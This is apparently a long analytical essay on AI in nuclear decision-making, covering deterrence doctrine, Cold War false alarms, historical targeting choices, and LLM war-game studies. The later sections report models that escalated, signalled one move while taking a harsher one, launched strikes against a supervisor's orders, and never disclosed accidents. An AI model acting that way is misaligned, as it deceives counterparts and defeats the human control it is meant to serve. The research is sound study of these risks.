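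The loss from ignoring a real attack is also harder to judge than it looks, because a country that waits can still retaliate. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* points out that the United States would answer a genuine attack in any case, so the option of launching on warning makes nuclear use more likely only when the warning is false. An early launch would let the United States use land-based missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy, but it would not save American cities from warheads already in flight. The value of those missiles depends on how much the country needs them when it also has submarines at sea. A smaller nuclear power with all its missiles in a few known silos would lose far more by waiting, so an estimate of the loss that is right for one country could be badly wrong for another.

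Some critics would fix the values in favour of caution. RSIS's *Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2025), a commentary by Alvin Chew and Asha Hemrajani, recommends that any LLM used in nuclear doctrine be biased towards de-escalation. In the formula, this means raising *L*<sub>false</sub>. A mistaken launch would be less likely, but the system would be slower to advise a response to a real attack, and an adversary who knew of the bias might push harder. This may well be a good trade, but it is a political choice that someone would have to make before the crisis.

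### Two ideas of deterrence

Software can also contribute to a war even when it works as intended. Specialists distinguish three kinds of escalation. Accidental escalation follows from something nobody planned, such as a technical malfunction. Deliberate escalation occurs when one side knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain or thinks it has to. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts on purpose but does not realise that the other will see the act as escalation. AI could add to all three, for example by reporting a missile that does not exist, recommending a strike to a hurried leader, or misreading a signal.

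Luba Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026) is mainly about misread signals. She argues that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence. In Western usage, a state deters by threatening a response and holds force in reserve as long as the threat works. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining". It covers active and preventive measures in peace and war, from diplomacy and information operations to the possible use of nuclear weapons. Western governments generally prefer clear signals, whereas Russia's 2024 nuclear policy is meant to keep the adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

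Suppose that during a war near its border, Russia moves nuclear warheads out of storage and fires a conventional missile at a remote airfield to deter NATO. Western developers have assumed that a state that only wants to deter will keep its forces in reserve, so their software treats both moves as preparations for an attack and recommends dispersing the bombers. Russian developers have assumed that a serious opponent acts early, so their software treats the dispersal as preparation for an attack too. Each side now has a machine assessment that the other is about to strike, even though neither program has malfunctioned.

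Zatsepina cites experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre who wrote in 2021 that AI should definitely support decisions about strategic nuclear forces by analysing the geopolitical and military situation, while officials make the final decision. She also describes "reflexive control", a Russian idea of shaping what an adversary perceives so that the adversary's own reasoning leads to the choice Russia wants. A program that always interprets the same signal the same way would be an easy target for this if Russian planners could find out how it worked.

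Zatsepina's argument is conceptual. She studied doctrine, speeches and the scholarly literature, and makes no claim about which AI systems Russia has installed. Even without AI, Western analysts misread Moscow by assuming that Russians think as they do. Zatsepina thinks AI would make this worse because it is fast, hard to question and apparently more objective than a person. She discusses other scholars who expect AI to help leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines, but replies that such benefits require transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which are rare. Her reply is too sweeping, since American developers could train a model on Russian doctrine without Moscow's trust. They would still struggle to work out what a particular move meant, because the doctrine is deliberately ambiguous.

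In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, James Johnson (2023) explains why this matters so much in a nuclear crisis. Deterrence depends on what an adversary fears and perceives, and each side has to show both that it is resolved to fight and that it is willing to hold back. Johnson thinks people need empathy, experience and a sense of history to interpret such mixed signals, and that the subtle ones would be lost in a faster crisis. He grants that AI tools could reduce leaders' mental load, and that his argument is mostly deductive because there is so little evidence about nuclear escalation.

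### Missing cases and hidden reasons

The lack of past nuclear wars limits any forecaster, but especially a program that learns from examples. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Marion Messmer stresses the difference between peacetime and crisis data. A program might learn from peacetime data that submarines leaving port are routine, but the same departures could mean something else in a crisis, and the program would have seen few examples of that. Data from other wars may not help much. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that records from Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide even to today's conventional conflicts.

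The existing nuclear record is also skewed. Zatsepina points out that governments may have kept many close calls secret, so a program could give biased advice without its users knowing what was missing. None of the known crises ended in a nuclear exchange, so a program trained on them could learn that standing firm is safe. More crises that ended the same way would strengthen that lesson, and the data would include a counterexample only after a nuclear exchange had happened.

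With so little evidence, the probabilities themselves are uncertain. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls them "fuzzy" and raises the question of how a prudent decision-maker should treat this added uncertainty. A figure of 91 per cent could rest on years of tested sensor data, or on a guess that might as easily have been 60. Waiting for another radar report is worth much more in the second case, but a decision-maker who sees only the number can't tell which case applies.

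These problems are harder to correct when a system's reasoning is opaque. Messmer adds that neural networks, the kind of machine learning behind LLMs, may not even reach the same decision twice. In the example of the two thresholds, anyone could see why the systems disagreed, because their designers had written the losses down. Suppose instead that developers train a neural network on the choices officers made in war games. If it recommends a launch, the reason could be strong evidence of an attack or a low value placed on foreign lives, and the officer reading the recommendation could not tell which. He could check the evidence against another sensor, but he could not correct the value placed on foreign lives without knowing what it was.

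*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that delegating decisions to AI could make them more rational. But AI abilities advance unevenly, so a system that excels at most things may miss something obvious to a person. The paper also quotes Johnson's warning that training on human data builds the biases of states and designers into weapon systems.

### How much of the criticism survives

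People also rely on crude measures. During the Vietnam War, Robert McNamara's Pentagon judged its progress partly by counting enemy dead, a blunder that *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* attributes to treating war as mathematics. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions about uncertainty "overwhelmingly overconfident". Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt complain in the Clingendael Spectator that critics of AI take human judgement on trust, although some leaders seek out risk. AI Frontiers predicts that no political leader would let a machine make this decision or follow its advice against their own judgement.

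These replies defeat any argument that assumes wise and careful officials. They are weaker against the point about omissions, because people can notice that a measure is failing. Many American officers in Vietnam distrusted the body count, and they had other evidence, such as what they saw in the villages. A program with a fixed objective has nothing else to check that objective against. If every command post uses the same program, they will all share its omissions, whereas a group of officers will tend to overlook different things. This advantage is modest, because overconfident officers may ignore what they notice.

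Supporters of AI can also argue that explicit weights are open to inspection, unlike a general's unstated view of how much an ally's trust is worth. According to *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, an intelligence analyst's decision to issue a warning depends partly on how he perceives the leader's preferences. Weights that the leader had approved in advance would replace this guesswork. The software could also leave the weighting to the president. If the probability of a real attack were 91 per cent, it could show that launching makes sense only if a mistaken launch would be less than about ten times as bad as ignoring a real attack. A president can consider that comparison and debate it with his advisers far more easily than he can question a bare recommendation to launch.

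This is the best answer to the threshold problem, but it works only when designers have written down the values separately from the probabilities. It doesn't help with a neural network that has learned to recommend actions directly. Inspection also can't reveal the correct number for alliance trust, because no correct number exists. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that people can fix a judgement in advance only when they can define the situations it will apply to. A ratio that a president approved in January might be wrong in June, after a coup in Moscow or the destruction of an ally's capital.

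LLMs weaken the criticism in a different way because, unlike earlier machines, they can take account of consequences their programmers didn't think of. If a planner asks an LLM about a strike, its answer can cover refugees, South Korean politics or the adversary's need to save face. In one of the simulated crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a model's explanation for its opponent's retreat was inexperienced leaders and domestic constraints.

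But an LLM can mention a consequence without giving it any weight. It could write movingly about civilian suffering and then recommend the strike it would have recommended anyway, and readers could not tell from the text whether the suffering had made any difference. Only experiments that change the facts and compare the recommendations could show how much it counted. Supporters also cannot claim that the same system both considers a wide range of consequences and is easy to inspect. People can inspect a short formula because it leaves out most of the world, whereas an LLM takes in far more but nobody can look inside it and see how it would weigh one consequence against another. Supporters could combine the two, using an LLM to suggest consequences and a simple formula to show how the choice depends on the weight given to each, but officials would then have to set the weights themselves.

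## What the false alarms and calculations of the nuclear age show

Both sides appeal to nuclear history. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, argues in Survival (2026) that people repeatedly prevented nuclear war by departing from their instructions. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* also treats human judgement as the margin of safety. Even Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay on how automation could make nuclear threats more effective, concede that people caught the false alarms of the Cold War. Supporters of AI can reply that people also caused some of those alarms, and that simple comparisons between instruments showed several to be false.

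### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland detected the Moon rising over Norway and reported it as a Soviet missile attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar had sent many more pulses, so the computer matched the echo to a recent pulse and placed the object within missile range. The Moon was left out of the certainty calculation because nobody had thought to include it.

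According to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language summary of Orlando's article, the radar station explained the mistake before anyone told the president. In the best-known version of the story, an officer at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, also asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. He was in New York for the UN General Assembly, which made an attack that day very hard to believe.

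On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a live NORAD computer. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Officers cancelled the alert because radar sites detected no missiles and, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, satellites detected no launches. Some officers had doubted the warning from the start. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, and they might have been more willing to believe the same warning during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962.

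Congress's auditors examined more than the technician's actions, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) explains that NORAD had been testing software on the computers that processed real warnings. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test centre. UPI (2019) reports that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter of the "tremendous danger" of the error.

The best-documented alarm came seven months later, on 3 June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reconstructed it for the Senate. At about 2.26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their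 aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed intercontinental missiles. After another pause, the Pentagon's command centre received its own report of submarine missiles.

A 46-cent chip had failed in a device that passed NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of attacking missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s, differently for each command post. The sensors and the computer that analysed their data were working properly.

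Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. No satellite or radar had detected anything, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and the posts were seeing different attacks. SAC and the Pentagon could check this themselves because the satellites and one type of radar sent them data directly as well as through NORAD. Three days later, engineers reproduced the fault by running the system in the same configuration, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that day, records that this second alarm did not reach a threat assessment conference, the stage at which senior officers join.

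NORAD added a program to check that its outgoing messages matched the incoming data, and stopped using test messages that looked like attack reports. SAC's duty officer had previously had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. After June 1980, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and only people could order a response. In 1985 GAO officials told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible, because starting a bomber's engines is many decisions away from dropping a bomb, but Soviet intelligence might still have noticed the preparations and drawn its own conclusions.

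On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning satellite reported one American missile launch and then four more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false alarms. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew, as Messmer notes, that the system was new and little tested. He could not wait for radar confirmation, because radars on Soviet territory could not detect any missiles until minutes later, when they rose above the horizon.

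Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. In Orlando's version, he broke the rules by doing nothing when procedure required him to report the attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that he reported a malfunction. If so, he did much of a duty officer's job, which is to assess the warning before passing it on. His superiors later reprimanded him.

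| False alarm | Source of the error | Evidence against an attack | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland, 1960 | Designers who forgot the Moon | Khrushchev's visit to New York | People, who traced the echoes |
| Training tape, 1979 | A person, and a practice of testing on live computers | Radars and satellites saw nothing | Other sensors, which staff checked |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | A machine | Direct sensor feeds, and displays that disagreed | Other sensors and an established procedure |
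| Petrov, 1983 | A machine that mistook sunlight for rocket flames | Too few missiles, from an unproven system | One person's judgement |

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the staff mainly compared instruments, which software can do faster. The program that NORAD installed after the chip failed would probably have stopped the alarm at once, but engineers wrote it in response to that failure. GAO remarked of another false alarm, in which a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". A programmer could also turn Petrov's reasoning into a rule that five missiles are too few to be an attack, but the rule would be dangerous because an adversary who discovered it could begin with a small strike on the leadership.

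Hart and Goldwater also worried about the staff. After the staff had decided that the data were false, there was some confusion while they looked for the source. The senators wondered whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack during that confusion. They thought checklists would be essential under such pressure, but doubted that anyone could write one for every scenario.

### Kyoto and Cuba

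Deciding what to do about an enemy differs from deciding whether a radar warning is correct. In May 1945 the committee that chose targets for the first atomic bombs gave Kyoto its highest rating. The city had about a million inhabitants, and industries had moved there as bombing destroyed other cities. The committee also counted Kyoto's standing as an intellectual centre in favour of bombing it, because the people there would better understand the significance of the weapon.

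Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused. Kyoto was Japan's former capital and a centre of its religion and art, and he had visited it in the 1920s. Stimson did not oppose the bomb, although he had warned President Truman that such weapons might completely destroy modern civilisation (Weiner, 2023, *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*). General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, kept trying to put Kyoto back on the list. In July Stimson took the matter to Truman. He wrote in his diary that destroying the city might so embitter the Japanese that they would never reconcile with the Americans and might turn to the Soviet Union instead. Truman agreed, and Nagasaki was added to the list.

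A program that ranked cities by the committee's criteria would have chosen Kyoto, and better data would only have strengthened that result. Stimson considered something the criteria left out, and the later alliance between Japan and the United States suggests that he was right to care about it. But sparing Kyoto did not reduce the number of bombs dropped. Kyoto survived partly because a powerful man had visited it, and no one of his rank spoke up for Nagasaki. Supporters of objective methods complain about this kind of arbitrariness.

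In the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, political judgement produced an option that was not under discussion at the start. American aircraft had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers first talked mostly about bombing them, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an invasion to follow. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he saw the problem as more political than military. Others, including the president's brother Robert, compared a surprise air attack to Pearl Harbor. Over several days the group came to support a naval blockade, which Kennedy called a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

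The blockade gave Khrushchev time to back down. Kennedy then promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Calling the blockade a "quarantine" and keeping the missile trade secret had no military value, but made it easier for both leaders to compromise without humiliation. An opinion piece in Stars and Stripes (2025) cites Kennedy's restraint as an example of judgement that AI lacks. An LLM today would readily suggest a quarantine or a secret trade because its training data includes accounts of the crisis, whereas Kennedy's advisers had to think of these options themselves.

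The crisis also shows how badly people can judge. Khrushchev gambled that he could install the missiles before anyone noticed. Washington did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. On 27 October, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By later accounts, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Kennedy did not know the torpedo existed, so his restraint alone could not have been enough. He also had almost a week to think before he announced anything. Robert Kennedy later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen something much riskier.

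### Earlier attempts to calculate

The wish to make nuclear judgement more objective is almost as old as the weapons. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, compared different ways of basing bombers. The Air Force planned to operate from overseas bases in wartime. RAND calculated that a surprise attack could destroy much of the force on the ground at those bases, and the Air Force moved towards using them mainly for refuelling. The analysis improved strategy by exposing a weakness that planners had neglected and making a successful first strike on the United States harder.

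In the 1960s McNamara's analysts asked how many warheads were enough. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would kill 30 per cent of the population and destroy 76 per cent of industry. With 800 warheads the figures would be 39 and 77 per cent. McNamara could use such estimates to turn down the services' requests for more weapons, but he could not tell from them how much destruction would deter the Soviet leaders. Officials based requirements, such as the ability to destroy half of Soviet industry, more on the point at which extra warheads added little destruction than on any evidence from Moscow.

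In 1960, US war planners made a nuclear attack more efficient without asking whether China should be a target. Until then, the Air Force and the Navy had made separate plans and sometimes aimed at the same targets. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, completed that December, coordinated them. It also called for attacks on China in a war with the Soviet Union, even if China was not fighting. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected at a briefing that a plan was not good if it killed millions of Chinese when it was not even their war.

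For decades, nuclear planners also calculated the damage from blast but left out fire, which would often have destroyed a larger area. Lynn Eden explains in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that military organisations had built up knowledge of blast and came to regard fire as too unpredictable to calculate. The omission made each weapon look less destructive than it was, so the plans seemed to need more weapons. Fire is a physical effect, and ought to be much easier to include in a formula than an ally's trust.

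The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, tried to measure the danger of war. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Under Operation RYAN, whose name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", KGB officers abroad watched for signs such as lights burning late in government offices and unusual blood drives. The KGB also had a computer model that combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors into a score for Soviet strength relative to the United States, which was fixed at 100. A 1990 review for the US president's intelligence advisory board reported that the KGB regarded 60 as a safe score, but the Soviet score had fallen to 45 by 1984.

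The model was consistent, since it applied the same weights every time, and it may have made Soviet leaders face an economic decline that their officials preferred not to mention. But its designers chose factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War, which for the Soviet Union had begun with a German surprise attack. The score measured relative strength, but the KGB read it as a measure of danger. A bad year for Soviet industry could therefore make an American attack seem more likely even if nothing had changed in Washington.

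The reports from abroad made matters worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but still reported the signs Moscow had asked for, which Moscow then took as evidence. More powerful software would not have corrected this, because the fault lay in what people collected and why. A modern warning system could develop the same fault if analysts learned which reports its operators wanted.

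In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the American alert. The 1990 review described his advice as fortunate but ill-informed, because he did not know how worried some Soviet officials were. The documents published by the National Security Archive confirm that senior figures had such fears, to varying degrees. The historian Simon Miles has argued that the Soviet leadership never seriously expected an attack. If he is right, RYAN did less harm than its critics think, but Moscow still learned very little from it about American intentions.

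### Orlando's argument

Orlando draws on Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, two founders of deterrence theory, to argue that deterrence needs time, communication and the chance to think again. People provide these partly because they are imperfect. They feel doubt and fear, and they hesitate before doing something terrible. A machine does not hesitate, and it has trouble recognising its own errors or a situation its designers did not foresee. According to RTVI's summary, Orlando concludes that a purely rational approach to deterrence leads to catastrophe. He would accept AI for analysing data, intelligence and making systems more reliable, but not for deciding to launch.

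People did catch errors that designers had failed to anticipate, and in 1960 and 1983 they used knowledge that was not in the computer. The history gives much less support to the claim about breaking the rules. In 1979 and 1980 the staff found the error by checking other sensors, as they were supposed to. In June 1980 SAC's rule called for an alert too readily, but SAC followed it and sent the crews to their bombers. Petrov is the only clear example of rule-breaking in the four incidents, and only if he did not report a malfunction. He later told the BBC that he was the one officer on his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues were trained to obey orders. If so, the outcome depended on which officer was on duty.

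The famous cases are also a tiny share of the warnings that people dealt with, nearly all of which they resolved by following procedure. For the 18 months to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events in that period led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the missile attack conference that would have brought in the president.

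Four false alarms that ended safely prove little about the risk. Suppose each serious false alarm has a chance *f* of ending in war. The chance that four in a row end safely is (1 − *f*)⁴, which stays above 5 per cent until *f* reaches about 53 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, four safe outcomes are therefore compatible with a one-in-two risk of war each time. Twenty safe outcomes would lower the upper limit on *f* only to about 14 per cent. Even these limits understate the possible risk, because if an alarm had ended in nuclear war, few historians would have survived to record it.

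These cases are also of limited use for comparing people with machines, because no nuclear attack ever followed a warning. An officer who dismissed every warning would have a perfect record, and so would a program that labelled every warning false. The cases show that people can reject a false warning, but they cannot show whether the same people would have believed a true one, which deterrence also requires.

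Details of the false alarms are also uncertain. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* opens with the account of Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, of being woken by a phone call on 9 November 1979 and nearly ringing the president before the alarm turned out to be false. Notes by General William Odom that became public in 2020 raise doubts about whether the call ever happened, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms. Soviet and Chinese files are much less open than American ones. There is even less evidence about AI, and Horowitz thinks it is too early to judge empirically how AI affects strategic stability.

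Orlando's conclusion is easier to defend without the claim about disobedience. In all four cases, people had some evidence from outside the faulty part and the authority to say that the machine was wrong. To protect that independence, Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the officers who judge whether the country is under attack separate from those who respond. A single AI system that both assessed the warning and ranked the options would undo this separation, even if a person still gave the order.

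### The arrival of the bomb and the arrival of AI

Many people now look to the early nuclear age for lessons about AI in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records a February 2026 meeting at which specialists discussed what those lessons might be. Hays notes that some of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation in November 1945 because they believed technical people have a duty to see that their work benefits humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create modern AI and now warn of its dangers, are in a similar position. A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, connects AI with nuclear weapons and asks nuclear states to strengthen human control over nuclear command and allow more time for checking information.

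The secrecy and racing of the nuclear age are also present in AI development. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a similar contest over AI among companies and governments. In nuclear command, mutual suspicion between Washington and Beijing could lead either government to build something dangerous in response to a rival programme that does not exist.

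The comparison also fails in other ways. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, mainly about AI that would surpass people at everything, points out that a nuclear test is hard to hide. In 1949 American aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, though some officials in Washington still refused to believe it had happened. An advance in AI leaves no such physical trace, and it may take years to change an economy or an army, whereas the bomb changed world politics within days. Governments built the first nuclear weapons in isolated laboratories, but private companies lead in AI and publish some of their models for anyone to use. A nuclear weapon can go off by accident but has no aims of its own, so nuclear security has mostly been about controlling people, while AI developers also have to control the system.

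An expert interviewed by Angry Planet adds that the underlying capacity of AI keeps evolving, while that of nuclear weapons does not. A rule about what software may do in a command post could be out of date within a year of its signing. It would also be hard to enforce, because Cold War arms control relied on using satellites to count silos, bombers and submarines, and satellite images could not show whether an LLM or an officer drafts a command post's threat assessments.

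## How AI models behave when asked about nuclear crises

Supporters of AI in nuclear command expect software to be more objective than people. Researchers can test this claim on LLMs because they can repeat the same crisis many more times with a model than with a person. Since 2024, they have had models act as national leaders or as leaders' advisers in simulated crises. The choices have depended on the model, the country it advised, whether it faced a deadline, and even the language it reasoned in.

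### The first war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had an LLM play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each simulation began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

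Elbaum and Panter recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that all the models escalated early on and none de-escalated over the two weeks. Nuclear attacks were rare, but the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted them. The most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base, which had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Its explanation for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." A model without this training is unlikely to be used in a command post, but the models that had it also escalated.

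In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had LLMs simulate the same teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts on strategy but could be more aggressive. Their choices also shifted when the scenario changed, and they made little use of information about the characters of the people involved. The game had no nuclear options, so its results concern escalation in general.

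The models in both studies are now long out of date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 later models. In some cases, models launched nuclear strikes against the supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, built a more detailed game for his paper *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

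On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game outright.

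Because signals and actions were separate, Payne could measure deception. When Claude acted at the bottom of the ladder, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the ladder, where the nuclear options begin, its actions went further than its signals in 70 per cent of cases, although nobody had instructed it to bluff.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games at tactical nuclear use or above | Games at strategic nuclear threat or above | Games at full-scale nuclear war |
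|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 2, both by accident |

Press reports mostly repeated one number, 95 per cent, or 20 of the 21 games. *AI Arms and Influence* gives this in its results as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, but in its discussion as the share with tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) repeats both claims, but also says that crossing the tactical threshold was less common than signalling.

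The figure for nuclear use is probably too high. It appears to count every action at or above the rung for a tactical strike, but two of the higher rungs are only threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were three separate games and nobody used one later in any of them, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent, which is still a very high rate.

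The game's rules help explain the models' behavior. A side gained ground by choosing a higher rung on the escalation ladder than its opponent, so a concession could only lose ground. Threats against cities earned their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. In one scenario, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they read about the nuclear taboo, the norm against using these weapons, and then an instruction to consider all options. None of the models chose any of the eight conciliatory options, even when losing badly, but people playing for points under the same rules might not have chosen them either.

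The differences between the models cannot be due to the rules. In a scenario about the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. A government that bought one of these models as an adviser would also get its tendency towards escalation or restraint.

The models' forecasts also differed, which matters for the proposal to use AI to predict an adversary's reactions. On average, GPT-5.2 predicted milder behavior than its opponents showed, and Gemini predicted harsher behavior. Claude's predictions had almost no average bias but could still be badly wrong. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, when Claude was far ahead, it interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

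### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. The deadline reversed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, but won six of eight with a deadline. The highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from deploying tactical nuclear weapons to somewhere between a threat against cities and a final warning. Claude had won every open-ended game, but lost four of its six games with a deadline.

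GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows how the deadline affected its decisions. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but that it had no later turn in which to recover and would otherwise certainly lose. It ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

GPT-5.2's change in behaviour under a deadline is the most worrying result for nuclear command, where a leader who wants to launch before incoming missiles hit has only minutes. An evaluator who tested the model only in open-ended crises would have called it cautious. People also change under a deadline, as Robert Kennedy recognised after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

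Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The deadline games also involved a feared first strike, the overthrow of the government or the loss of vital territory, so he could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the stakes. The mineral contest suggests that time itself mattered, because national survival was not at issue there. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is better designed to isolate the effect of time, since it varies the time horizon, the number of players and communication separately.

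Accidents further complicate the results. Whenever a side chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

Three games reached full-scale nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it, on turn 4 of the scenario in which whoever struck first was promised survival. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and, in another, a series of tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. The accident rule turned both into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, takes its title from this two-to-one ratio. It objects that accidents only made things worse and that each model's totals include them. It adds that even the most aggressive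 model chose tactical nuclear use or higher in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

The critique is right that GPT-5.2's two wars are weak evidence of what the model would choose. But the accident rule did produce one useful finding. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the other side about an accident, and none ever did. Their opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression, the same error Jervis described in human leaders. However, most of the nuclear moves the models saw were deliberate, so assuming intent was usually correct.

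### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used short scenarios instead of a game to get a much larger sample. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

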